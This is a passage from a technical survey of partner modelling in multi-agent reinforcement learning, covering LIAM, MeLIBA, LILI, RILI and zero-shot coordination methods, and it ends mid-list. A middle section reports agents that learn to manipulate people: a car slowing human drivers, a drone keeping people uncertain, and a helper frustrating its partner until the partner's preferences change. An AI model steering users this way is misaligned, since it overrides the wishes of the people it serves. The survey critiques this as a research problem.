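1. The program picks one of ten fixed partner policies at random and doesn't reveal which one to the ego agent.
2. At every step, the encoder takes in the ego agent's latest observation and its previous action, and outputs an embedding $z_t$. The encoder is a *recurrent* network, meaning that it carries a memory forward from step to step.
3. The ego agent's policy receives its current observation and $z_t$, and chooses an action.
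4. The decoder receives $z_t$ alone. It reconstructs what the partner is observing and gives a probability for each action the partner might take.
5. After several steps, one update adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error. A separate update adjusts the policy to raise the ego agent's own return and leaves the encoder as it is.

The reconstruction loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[\lVert \hat{o}(z_t) - o'_t\rVert^2 - \log \hat{\pi}(b_t \mid z_t)\right], \qquad z_t = f(o_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1}).$$

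Here $H$ is the episode length, $o$ and $a$ are the ego agent's observations and actions, and $o'$ and $b$ are the partner's. The encoder is $f$, and $\hat{o}$ and $\hat{\pi}$ are the decoder's two outputs. The first term in the sum is the squared error in the decoder's estimate of the partner's observation. The second is small when the decoder gives a high probability to the partner's actual action. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

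Only the loss uses the partner's records, so after training the encoder runs without them or the decoder. It has learned what the partner is usually seeing and doing when the ego agent's own observations change in a certain way.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three environments. In *double speaker-listener*, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour and has to communicate it in a message. Different partners use different codes for the same colours. In *level-based foraging*, agents and food have levels, and agents can pick up a piece of food only if their levels add up to at least the food's level. The ego agent sees four cells in each direction, while its partner sees the whole grid. In *predator-prey*, the ego agent is the prey of three predators. It gains a point if a single predator catches it and loses a point if two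 or more catch it together.

They compared LIAM with five other methods, which differ mainly in what they use of the partner's data:

| Method | Partner data in training | Partner data after training |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Observations and actions | Observations and actions |
| LIAM | Observations and actions | None |
| Contrastive (CARL) | Observations and actions | None |
| Classifier (CBAM) | Which of the ten policies it is | None |
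| VariBad | None | None |
| No partner model | None | None |

CARL learns to match the ego agent's and the partner's records of the same episode. VariBad learns to predict the ego agent's own next observations and rewards. The agent without a partner model is still recurrent, so it can remember what has happened.

In all three environments, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the full-information method than to those of the agent without a partner model. Knowing which partner it has helps an agent less than knowing what the partner is seeing and doing. The classifier, which identifies the partner, came close to LIAM only in double speaker-listener, where the ten partners differ sharply, and it fell well behind there too when there were 100 partners.

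In one episode of double speaker-listener, the ego agent was red but couldn't see this. The decoder's values for red, green and blue all started at about 0.3. By step 7 the value for blue was the highest, and the ego agent was walking toward the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing how the partner reacted. After about ten steps the estimate changed to red, and the ego agent turned around. The partner's reactions presumably revealed its code, and so what its messages meant. On average, the decoder got both the ego agent's colour and the partner's action right more than 90% of the time after 10 steps.

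Papoudakis and colleagues also removed parts of LIAM one at a time in this environment. Returns dropped significantly when the decoder reconstructed only the partner's observations or only its actions, or when the encoder received only the ego agent's observations or only its actions. Returns were lowest when the decoder reconstructed the ego agent's own data instead of the partner's. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having the partner's data during training.

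If the partner's actions have no effect on what the ego agent observes, the encoder can only output an average over all partners. The method may also work badly with camera images, because the reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally and most pixels have nothing to do with the partner. The evaluation used the same partners as training, so the results show that LIAM can identify a familiar behaviour from a partial view, but not how well it handles new partners.

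### MeLIBA: keeping the uncertainty

LIAM's partners choose each action from what they currently observe, but the partners in the game of Chicken have to count the ego agent's swerves. Zintgraf and colleagues built *MeLIBA* (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents) for partners that need this kind of memory. They adopted ToMnet's distinction between character and mental state, and had the ego agent maintain a belief about each.

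MeLIBA represents each partner with a permanent variable $m$ and a temporal variable $m_t$, which can change at every step. A recurrent encoder reads the history of the game and outputs a mean and a spread for each variable, which together describe the belief $q_t$. A recurrent decoder uses values of $m$ and $m_t$ to predict what the partner will do for the rest of the game. Unlike LIAM, MeLIBA assumes that the ego agent can see the full state and all of the partner's actions, even after training.

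Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the partner's actual future actions, but computing this means summing over every possible value of the hidden variables. Zintgraf and colleagues instead maximise a quantity that is never larger than the logarithm of that probability, the *evidence lower bound*:

$$\text{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\left[\log p(\text{partner's future actions} \mid m, m_t)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q_t \,\Vert\, q_{t-1}\right).$$

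The first term rewards good predictions, averaged over the current belief. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the previous one, and acts as a charge for changing one's mind. Suppose that the belief about a single variable moves from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The charge is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1^2 + 0.5^2 - 1 - \ln 0.5^2\right) \approx 0.82.$$

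If the new belief raises the predicted probability of each future action from 0.5 to 0.9, the log probability of each action rises by $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$. Two such actions are enough to justify changing the belief, but a single odd move that does little to help predict future actions is not.

The ego agent's policy takes the current state, the means and the spreads as input, and learns to raise the ego agent's return. As in LIAM, training the policy doesn't alter the encoder. Zintgraf and colleagues wanted to test whether learning to predict the partner is enough to produce a useful belief.

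An earlier method, *LIOM*, gives the policy one random sample from the belief instead of the whole belief. In the two-door example, after the partner takes one step toward room A, a policy that receives the whole belief opens door A, for an expected value of 8. A policy that receives a sample gets "A" with probability 0.8 and "B" with probability 0.2. The sample matches what the partner wants only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), so opening the sampled door is worth 6.8 on average, while clearing both doorways is worth 7. A helper that receives only a sample therefore does best by ignoring it and always clearing both doorways, as it would if it had never watched its partner.

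A sample also doesn't show how uncertain the agent's belief about its partner is, so an agent that sees only samples can't use that uncertainty to decide whether to wait or test its partner.

The uncertainty can be represented without a mean and a spread. LIAM's embedding is a single point, but the three values of about 0.3 at the start of the colour episode match an even split between three colours. Papoudakis and colleagues tried a version with explicit beliefs, and it did worse than ordinary LIAM. They think the penalty for changing the belief was too strict. Their policy received only the mean, so the experiment didn't test what a policy can do with the whole belief.

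In Chicken, MeLIBA used one number each for $m$ and $m_t$. After one or two rounds with the quicker partners, $m$ clearly separated the partner types, while $m_t$ tracked the number of swerves. A version without $m_t$ did worse because it could not represent a partner that counts, and LIOM did much worse than that version. Since neither has a temporal variable, Zintgraf and colleagues attribute the gap between them to sampling. LIOM improved somewhat with a larger embedding, which suggests that its poor performance was partly due to random noise in a tiny embedding.

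The other test, *Treasure Hunt*, is a cooperative game in which two agents collect coloured coins and take them to the bank of the same colour. A correct delivery earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Two of the three partners each collect a single colour, and the third alternates between colours. The ego agent does best by finding out which coins its partner will leave for it.

| Method | Average return |
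|---|---|
| MeLIBA | 10.1 |
| MeLIBA without the temporal variable | 10.0 |
| LIOM (one sample from the belief) | 10.2 |
| RL² (recurrent policy, no partner model) | 7.7 |
| One policy for all partners | 1.3 |

Here, sampling made no measurable difference. A partner's preferred colour probably becomes obvious after a few coins, and samples from a narrow belief are nearly identical. Sampling matters most while the ego agent is still unsure and a wrong guess has serious consequences. The argument for using the whole belief is sound, but the experimental support comes from one small game.

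### Recurrent agents without a partner model

RL² is a recurrent policy that takes in states, actions and rewards and is trained only to increase its return. In Chicken it learned the best strategy as quickly as MeLIBA. In Treasure Hunt it did worse, although Zintgraf and colleagues could partly infer the partner's type from RL²'s memory. It is therefore an open question whether an agent needs a separate partner model or whether memory and the right training task would be enough.

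Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) argue in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* that a separate model isn't necessary. They trained a plain recurrent agent, with no decoder or prediction task, in the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks earn a shared reward for every soup they serve. The agent's partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions, with separate waiting times for preparing ingredients and for serving. The agent had an extra action for choosing which of these two jobs its partner did.

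The agent learned to give partners the job they were faster at. It also served more soup than both an agent without memory and a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. The test partners had new combinations of speeds, although two of the five waiting times tested had also occurred in training.

To find out what the agent had stored, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speed from the recurrent network's memory. Such a simple classifier can succeed only if the memory already contains the information in an accessible form. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent spent time with its partner.

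The agent could also adapt during an episode. In one test, its partner switched halfway through from being good at preparing ingredients to being good at serving. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved its partner from preparing to serving. The agent's memory came to resemble that of an agent whose partner had been good at serving from the start.

In another test, the ego agent saw only its own square, its direction and whatever it was holding. Its partners ranged from perfectly competent to completely random. The ego agent still averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

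Partner modelling emerged strongly only under certain conditions. When the ego agent could not choose its partner's job, the probes recovered much less about the partner's speeds, even less than from the agent trained with a single partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues also had to choose an intermediate speed for the ego agent. If it was too fast, it settled on a policy that didn't depend on the partner, and if it was too slow, it struggled to learn to cook at all.

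These results show that a separate partner model isn't always necessary, but they don't show that one is useless, because Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't train LIAM, MeLIBA or any other explicit model in the same kitchens. Where the comparison has been made, a recurrent agent without a partner model did worse than LIAM in all three of LIAM's test environments and worse than MeLIBA in one of two. Such an agent learns about its partner only as far as doing so raises its reward in training, whereas a decoder gives the encoder a training signal at every step, whether or not the partner's behaviour affects the reward.

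The partners in the kitchen also all wanted more soup, so there was no difference in goals for the agent to discover. Its memory contained their speeds, which are useful for dividing up work. A plain recurrent agent would have a reason to store a shopper's preferences only if its training reward depended on them.

### Behaviour as a function

An embedding can distinguish partners without capturing how they choose. For example, if a shop's night-time customers happen to prefer cheap shoes, an encoder can separate them from other customers by the hour of their visit and learn nothing about their preferences. It will then fail when one of them shops at noon. Grover and colleagues' identification task allows such shortcuts because the encoder can use any difference between two agents' episodes to reduce the loss.

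*Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) treats a policy as a function from states to actions, much as other researchers treat an image as a function from positions to colours. One network represents this function for everyone, and a vector of 64 numbers adjusts its inner layers to produce the behaviour of one individual. The method, *Behavioral INR*, has no encoder. To describe a new episode, it starts with a fresh vector and adjusts it in 40 small steps until the network's output matches the recorded actions. Because the error depends only on what a person does in each situation, information about where they tend to go can't reduce it by itself.

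The main tests measured how well linear probes could tell the same individuals apart in unfamiliar situations. The training used no names. With the longest recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the probes were right every time with Behavioral INR, while the three main alternatives reached between 50% and 76%. Behavioral INR also came first with Formula 1 drivers on a held-out track, but with only 19% accuracy, compared with 15% for the runner-up.

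The method did not do best in every test. On chess players from the site Lichess, it reached 50%, compared with 70% for a method that encodes past moves. On people guiding robot arms, it also reached 50%, while one alternative identified all of them. Shortcuts are a weakness only if they later stop working, and Kang and Narasimhan think they work well here because chess players repeat their openings and the people guiding the arms have typical movements.

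A low prediction error doesn't guarantee that an embedding has captured what is distinctive about a partner. On the longest hopping recordings, Behavioral INR identified the policies perfectly, but its typical error in predicting actions was 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the method that identified policies with 76% accuracy.

Behavioral INR assumes that each person follows one policy for a whole episode, so it has no counterpart to ToMnet's mental-state embedding. Kang and Narasimhan have not yet tested whether an ego agent that receives these embeddings responds better to its partner.

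## What the embeddings still need a reward for

An embedding distinguishes partners by what they do, but it doesn't encode what would be good for them. An agent with only the embedding has no reason to prefer one response to another, because that preference comes from the training reward.

In the two-door example, a helper trained with the original table of outcomes as its reward learns to open door A once the embedding $d$, the partner's lead in steps toward room A, reaches 1. If slow clearing were worth 9, the helper should open door A only once $d$ reaches 2, when opening it is worth 9.4. A guard whose job is to keep the partner out would use the same $d$ to decide which door to lock. The partner's steps and the embedding are the same in all three cases, and only the reward differs.

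An accurate embedding is as useful to an opponent as to a helper. For example, an assistant could use an embedding of a shopper to find them cheaper shoes, while a shop could use it to predict whether they would pay a higher price.

### Opening the wall

Keurulainen and colleagues tested how much an embedding adds to a helper that already has a training reward. Their helper sees the first four steps of four walks by the same walker, each in a different layout. The walker then starts in a new layout, and the helper decides from the starting position whether to open the shortcut through the wall. Each step gives a reward of -1, arriving gives +1, and opening the wall gives the helper -1.

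An encoder turns the observed steps into an embedding of just two numbers. A policy network takes the embedding and the new layout, and chooses whether to open the wall. Keurulainen and colleagues trained this helper in three ways:

- *End to end*: reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, using only the reward.
- *Action prediction*: the encoder first learns to predict the walker's next move from recordings, without any reward. Reinforcement learning follows.
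- *Goal labels*: the encoder first learns to predict the walker's destination, which the developers reveal during this phase only. Reinforcement learning follows.

The experiment also included two helpers trained for comparison, one that saw no earlier walks and one that received the true destination. The difference between those two, 0.34, measures how much knowing the destination helps.

| Helper | Average return | Share of the gap closed |
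|---|---|---|
| Sees no earlier walks | −4.82 | 0% |
| End to end | −4.66 | 47% |
| Action prediction | −4.59 | 68% |
| Goal labels | −4.59 | 68% |
| Receives the true destination | −4.48 | 100% |

The end-to-end result is the least certain. Its margin of 0.08 would put the share anywhere between 24% and 71%, and training depended heavily on the random starting point. Pre-training made learning faster and more consistent. Predicting actions worked as well as learning from goal labels, which helps developers who have recordings of people but don't know what those people wanted.

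The differences are small in absolute terms. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the best embeddings save the equivalent of about a quarter of a step per walk compared with not watching the walker. A helper that sees only the layout does 0.37 better than one that always opens the wall, so the layout and the reward contribute more here than knowledge of the walker does.

About a third of the gap remains even with goal labels. One likely reason is that the encoder averages over maps of the walker's positions. A walk from left to right then looks the same as one through the same cells from right to left, although the two may lead to different destinations.

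With end-to-end training, the embeddings clustered by destination, although nobody had told the helper which walker wanted what. Keurulainen and colleagues describe this as a spontaneously arising capability similar to inverse reinforcement learning. That somewhat overstates the similarity, because inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward function that can score outcomes nobody has tried, whereas the clusters only group similar walkers. The policy still has to learn from rewards what to do for each group.

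If the penalty for opening the wall rose from 1 to 3, pre-training on actions would still produce the same encoder, because the walkers never incur the penalty. But wherever the shortcut saves two steps, the right decision would change from opening the wall to leaving it closed, and the helper could learn this only from new rewards.

The method would also need many scored decisions. Training ran for 60,000 updates with a batch size of 256, or about 15 million scored decisions if every batch was new. That is feasible in a simulated grid, but no shop could ask test users to score 15 million purchases.

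The returns in the table are averages over the last 51,200 trials of training, so the helper met new layouts, but all the walkers came from the four types it had trained with. The experiment shows that a helper can recognise one of four familiar types from a few steps and use that knowledge. It doesn't test the helper with a walker that has a fifth goal or different habits.

### Copying instead of scoring

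In *imitation learning*, an agent copies recorded behaviour, so developers don't have to give it rewards. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) includes a study in which people played Overcooked with agents that adapted to them. The agents used only the person's actions, not true or estimated rewards. Only two of the five kinds of adaptive policy reached a score of 20 after adapting.

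Imitation learning is an exception to the need for a reward signal, but it still depends on a judgement of what counts as good play, which comes from the recordings. Good recordings are easy to define in a kitchen where everyone wants more soup. A helper for people with different wishes would have to copy someone who had already worked out what each of them wanted.

### When the reward is also an input

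Keurulainen's helper needs no rewards after training. Ghosh and colleagues point out that most related methods, which train an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one, still need rewards after deployment. One example is LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), from *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020). LILI is designed for an agent that repeatedly meets the same partner. The partner keeps one strategy during each interaction, then changes it in response to what the agent did.

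In the simplest test, the ego agent chases a target on a circle without ever seeing it. The ego agent knows its own position, and its reward at each step is lower the farther it is from the target. Rewards from three places that aren't in a line are enough to locate the target. Between interactions, the target moves a fixed distance clockwise if the ego agent finished inside the circle and counterclockwise if it finished outside. The ego agent can therefore use its rewards and final position from one interaction to work out where the target will be in the next. Without the rewards, it couldn't correct its guesses about the target's position.

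LILI learns this kind of inference from experience. Write $\tau^i$ for the ego agent's record of interaction $i$, which contains its states $s$, actions $a$ and rewards $r$. The encoder $E$ turns the record into a prediction of the partner's next strategy, $z^{i+1} = E(\tau^i)$, a list of eight numbers. A decoder uses this prediction to reconstruct what happens to the ego agent in the next interaction. Training maximises

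$$\sum_{i=2}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p\left(s^i_{t+1},\, r^i_t \mid s^i_t,\, a^i_t,\, E(\tau^{i-1})\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of interactions and $H$ the number of steps in each. The partner's own actions appear nowhere in this objective. LILI represents a partner entirely by its effect on the ego agent's states and rewards.

The policy takes the current state and the predicted strategy, and learns to maximise

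$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, z^i)\right].$$

The inner sum is the reward from one interaction, and the outer sum runs over all future interactions. The ego agent's actions now affect the partner's next strategy, and some strategies bring the ego agent more reward than others. The policy therefore learns to steer the partner toward those strategies, although no term in the objective directly rewards influence. Xie and colleagues also trained a version that maximises only the reward of the current interaction, which removes the incentive to steer.

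The version without influence reached the target wherever it went. Full LILI sometimes stopped short or overshot to keep the target moving back and forth near the ego agent's starting point, where it was always quick to reach. Its average reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that could see the target and −5.05 for an ordinary reinforcement learner with no model of the target. LILI did worse when the target's move depended on more of the past interactions. When it depended on the last eleven, LILI scored −4.49, not much better than the ordinary learner.

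### Air hockey

Xie and colleagues then had two robot arms play air hockey. The ego agent blocked shots from the other arm, which aimed left, middle or right depending on where the blocker had last stopped. The blocker could see its own position and how far down the table the puck was, but not the puck's left-right position. It got that information only through the reward, which penalized the sideways distance between its paddle and the puck. Each block earned 1 point, plus 1 more if the shot was on the left.

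A blocker moving at random stopped 18% of shots. The ordinary learner specialised in one side of the table and stopped 44%, while LILI stopped 91% of the last 100 shots it faced. LILI also drew 41% of shots to the left, where blocks earned double the reward, whereas the version without influence faced an even spread. No blocker could have drawn more than half of the shots to the left, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

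The rule also shows how the blocker could steer the striker. When the puck ended up to the left of the blocker, the striker aimed left if its last shot had gone down the middle, and down the middle if its last shot had gone left. A blocker that always stood slightly to the right of the puck, and stopped it with the edge of its paddle, would therefore face alternating left and middle shots.

This trick probably explains why full LILI didn't work with people. Xie and colleagues had planned to test it on human opponents but found it too brittle, because it blocked with the edges of its paddle and people don't shoot precisely. They tested only the version without influence, which blocked 29 of 40 shots by one expert, while the ordinary learner blocked 18. According to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, the expert followed the same pattern of strategies as the robot striker. The experiment therefore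 shows that LILI's predictions can still work when the opponent's aim is imperfect, but not that LILI can predict how a person would choose to play.

An air-hockey robot can still receive rewards after deployment, because developers can fit the table with sensors that track the puck. A shopping assistant has no sensor for how much a customer likes a pair of shoes. To predict anything about the customer's next purchase, LILI's encoder would need a satisfaction score for every earlier one.

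Rewards matter less in some of LILI's other tests. In a driving game, for example, the other car merges into whichever lane the ego agent last used to pass. The ego agent could predict that lane from its own record of which lanes it used.

### Partners who change how they adapt

LILI assumes that the partner's rule for changing strategy stays the same. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops this assumption. For example, a robot might push four coloured blocks toward a person, who stacks them into a tower. Some people put the closest block at the bottom and others at the top, so the same arrangement leads to different towers.

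RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent) differs from LILI in two ways. Its encoder is a recurrent network that reads the last four interactions instead of one, which lets it work out which rule the current partner follows. Its decoder reconstructs only rewards. With $r^j$ for the list of rewards in interaction $j$ and $\xi^j$ for the ego agent's states and actions, training minimises

$$\sum_j \left\lVert r^j - D\left(\xi^j,\, E(\tau^{j-4}, \dots, \tau^{j-1})\right)\right\rVert.$$

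A RILI embedding summarises whatever helps to predict the ego agent's rewards. Unlike an embedding that only predicts actions, it carries information about what is good for the ego agent. If the partner supplied the rewards, the embedding would instead carry information about what is good for the partner, but the partner would have to keep supplying them.

In simulation, Parekh and colleagues trained RILI with three partners who followed different rules and had a 1% chance of being replaced after each interaction. RILI did better on average than LILI and the other methods without access to the partner's strategy. For partners with unfamiliar rules, they added a procedure for use after deployment:

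1. Freeze the policy, and keep training the encoder and decoder on the rewards received with the new partner.
2. Select a varied set of action sequences that the robot used with earlier partners.
3. Use the decoder to predict the total reward of each sequence with the new partner, and carry out the best one.

This makes adaptation faster, because the robot only has to learn how the new partner reacts, not how to push blocks. It also makes the robot depend more on rewards, which are now training data for every new partner as well as input to the encoder.

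Parekh and colleagues tested the procedure with 18 people, each of whom built 35 towers. The robot's reward depended on how closely the tower matched a target that the participants didn't know. They followed one of three assigned building rules, two of which the robot had trained on. In the last five rounds, RILI earned significantly more than SILI, an earlier method that steers partners toward a stable strategy. SILI often left all four blocks at similar distances, so people stacked them more or less at random.

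This is better evidence than there is for LILI, since the partners were people and one of their rules was new to the robot. But 35 rounds is generous, because four blocks can be stacked in only 24 orders. If the person sticks to a rule, a robot that tried every order would find the right one within 24 rounds. The groups were also small, with about three people for each combination of method and rule.

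### Influencing a partner is not serving it

The participants in the tower study helped the robot get the tower its reward favoured, and their own preferences had no part in that reward. That is acceptable in an experiment on influence, but a helper is supposed to serve the preferences of the person it helps.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines a robot's policy as influential if it earns the robot more reward than the policy it started with and the human behaves differently in response. The definition doesn't include the human's reward. In the paper's driving studies, the two rewards were almost opposites, since people scored points for making progress along the road and the autonomous car scored points for slowing them down.

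Participants in the first study noticed what the autonomous car was doing. Forty-five took part online and 10 drove a simulated car in person, and each met the autonomous car 36 times. The car used a fixed model of how drivers respond, and at first it made many of them yield. By the end, the online participants chose to pass it more often, and the in-person drivers got further along the road.

Sagheb and colleagues treat this as a problem to solve. They show that methods like LILI are simplified versions of a more general approach, in which the robot also models how a person's way of responding changes over time. A car using the general approach kept slowing 20 new drivers over 60 encounters each. The drivers found it harder to predict than the alternatives and felt they had to change their behaviour more. In a related experiment, a drone earned extra reward for keeping people uncertain about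 what it was trying to do. It spent less time backing away from people who crossed its path, but few people would want a personal assistant trained this way.

Influence can still be benign. Slowing drivers near roadworks protects them and the workers, and a good teacher changes a student's behaviour on purpose. A helper can hardly avoid influencing its partner anyway, because the partner will respond to what it does. Allowing influence but giving the robot its partner's own reward goes wrong if the partner's preferences can change, though the approach seems natural.

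Suppose the two-door game repeats every day, and the helper knows which room its partner wants and receives the same reward as the partner. The partner keeps wanting the same room if it gets in, and switches to the other if it finds the door shut. Getting into the room it wants is worth 11 for room A and 10 for room B. The partner currently wants room B. Opening door B every day earns 10 a day. Opening door A every day earns nothing on the first day and 11 a day after that, because the partner then wants room A. The two policies are level at 110 after eleven days, and the second is ahead from the twelfth day on. The helper can therefore learn to manipulate its partner by frustrating it until it wants something else, even though their rewards are always identical.

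*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this problem in general. Methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for changing what its users want, in ways the users may not welcome. A partial remedy the paper considers is to have the system plan less far ahead. In the two-door game, a helper that plans one day at a time always opens door B, and in air hockey the steering disappeared when LILI planned for only one interaction. But such a helper also gives up useful long-term influence, such as teaching. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

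### Which methods need a reward, and when

All five methods in the table below need a reward during training. LIAM, MeLIBA and LILI use the ego agent's own reward, and maximising it helps the partner only where the two agents' interests coincide. AdaptDQN and Keurulainen's helper use a reward meant to reflect what the partner wants.

LILI is the only one of the five methods whose partner model depends on rewards after deployment. Zintgraf and colleagues include the ego agent's rewards in MeLIBA's history, but they train its beliefs only to predict the partner's actions. In Chicken, the rewards are redundant because the two drivers' moves already determine them.

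| Method | What the ego agent sees in deployment | Reward in training | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAM | Its own observations and past actions | Its own | None |
| MeLIBA | The full state, all agents' actions and its own rewards | Its own | Part of the history, but not needed in principle where states and actions determine it |
| LILI | Its current state, and its states, actions and rewards from the last interaction | Its own | Required |
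| AdaptDQN | The state and the partner's actions | A reward function for every training type | None |
| Keurulainen's helper | The first four steps of four earlier walks, and the new layout | The walker's, minus the penalty for opening the wall | None |

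## Partners unlike those seen in training

Keurulainen's helper and LIAM faced only familiar partners in their tests, but after deployment an agent meets partners its developers never saw. A kitchen where two cooks make soup shows four ways in which such a partner can be new:

- *A new mix of familiar habits.* The agent has trained with cooks who chop slowly and with cooks who serve quickly, and now meets one who does both.
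- *A new skill level.* The cook is clumsier or faster than anyone in training, or can't use a knife at all.
- *A new convention.* The cook passes onions over the left counter, whereas all the training partners used the right. Either counter works if both cooks use the same one.
- *A new goal.* The cook cares more about a clean kitchen than about the amount of soup.

Coping with one kind of unfamiliar partner is weak evidence that an agent will cope with another. An agent can often handle a new mix of habits by blending responses it already has, but a new convention requires it to drop a response that always worked before. Mon-Williams and colleagues' recurrent agent coped with new combinations of speeds, while Grover and colleagues' speaker did much worse with listeners who interpreted its messages in new ways. If a partner has a new goal, what counts as doing well also changes, so an agent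 could predict the partner's every move and still help with the wrong thing.

### What Overcooked tests

Most benchmarks, including Overcooked, vary the partner's habits, skill and conventions but keep the goal fixed and known. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes the field as cooperation with unseen partners under shared rewards. Zhang and colleagues are an exception because they withhold the real task's reward from their agents. A shared score makes methods easy to rank, but the ranking applies only to partners who are trying to maximise that score.

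Overcooked may not test conventions very well. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. They then paired agents from different training runs, which is called *cross-play*. In the Counter Circuit layout, the average score fell from 163 in self-play to 59 in cross-play.

The agents may have scored lower with strangers because they had settled on incompatible conventions, or because strangers led them into situations they had never practised. To separate these explanations, Gessler and colleagues collected situations from games between the ten agents and used them as starting points for later training games. Each agent still practised only with copies of itself, so no pair could develop a common convention. The cross-play score rose to 140 in Counter Circuit. In Forced Coordination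 it rose from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that agents scored with copies of themselves.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar situations. The evidence is weaker for the Coordination Ring kitchen, where cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198 but stayed 71 points below self-play. Their new version of the game hides information from the cooks, so one sometimes has to show the other what to make. All the methods they tried struggled in many of the new kitchens, especially where partners had to agree on a protocol during the game.

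LIAM and MeLIBA have now also been tested with unfamiliar partners. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, compares both with other methods in foraging, Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. Because a low score may only reflect a weak partner, the comparison divides each score by an estimate of the best score possible with that partner. A score of 60 where the best possible is 80 becomes 0.75, while 100 out of a possible 200 becomes 0.5. No method was consistently best, and modelling the partner helped mainly in tasks with distinct roles.

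### Making training partners varied

Self-play prepares agents poorly for unfamiliar partners, so developers train them with a population of partners. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) trains several agents by self-play from different random starting points and keeps weaker copies from earlier in their training. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) adds a reward for varied behaviour across the population. CoMeDi searches for partners that score badly with one another, since that suggests they follow different conventions.

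A population contains only as many strategies as it has members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, used a generative model to produce more. Their method, *GAMMA*, records games between members of a population, or between people, and trains a *variational autoencoder* on them. This is an encoder-decoder pair whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread, as MeLIBA's does. After training, the program can draw a random embedding $z$ and let the decoder play as a partner $\mu_z$ who was not in the recordings. The ego agent's policy $\pi$ then learns to maximise

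$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\left[V(\pi, \mu_z)\right],$$

where $V$ is the expected shared return and $p(z)$ is the distribution of embeddings.

Liang and colleagues tested the result with 80 people in two difficult kitchens. In one, where cooks could make onion or tomato soup, an agent trained directly with the MEP population scored 64, and one trained with partners generated from that population scored 88. The best agents trained with partners sampled from around the average embedding of a small set of human games. The generative model could only blend strategies already in its data. No CoMeDi partner had learned to use tomatoes, so the partners generated from that population didn't use them either.

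A newer approach makes partners differ by putting obstacles in their way. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, pick one or more states and penalise the training partners for entering them:

$$\tilde R(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s' \in \tilde S].$$

Here $R$ is the shared reward, $a$ now stands for all the agents' actions together, $\tilde S$ is the set of blocked states and $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty. In practice, a weaker penalty also applies to nearby states. A partner that has to avoid the cell beside the stove finds another way to make soup. The ego agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself, and receives the ordinary reward without penalties. The method blocks a state less often if blocking it ruins the partner's performance.

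The following table gives agents' scores when they play with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs of the same method. In *Spread*, four agents start in the middle of a grid and must reach four different destinations. There are 24 equally good ways to divide up the destinations, so success depends almost entirely on the agents following the same convention for who goes where.

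| Training method | Spread, copies | Spread, strangers | Counter Circuit, copies | Counter Circuit, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 990 | 77 | 158 | 32 |
| FCP | 987 | 236 | 103 | 107 |
| MEP | 960 | 128 | 87 | 83 |
| GAMMA | 943 | 146 | 66 | 74 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 246 | 168 |

With unfamiliar partners, FCP, MEP and GAMMA lose little or none of their score in Counter Circuit, an Overcooked layout, but most of it in Spread. Someone who had seen only the Overcooked results would have concluded that these methods could handle new conventions.

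State blocking performed best with unfamiliar partners in both games, and it also ranked first in all five Overcooked kitchens in a study with 40 people. Part of its lead may come from tuning, because Kang and colleagues adjusted its settings for each game but followed the official implementations of the older methods.

*Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes another source of varied partners. The agent would learn a model of its environment with a separate embedding for its teammate, and could then practise with imagined teammates. The paper describes an architecture and an evaluation protocol but reports no results.

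### TALENTS: recognising a strategy and noticing a change

GAMMA's main agent has no explicit model of its current partner. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) add one in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. Their method, *TALENTS*, trains an agent in four steps.

1. Record several hundred games between members of a population.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on them. The encoder turns 50 steps of one player's behaviour into eight numbers, and the decoder uses these numbers to predict the player's next 50 actions.
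3. Group the embeddings into clusters, each of which stands for a strategy. A standard measure of how well the clusters separate determines how many there are.
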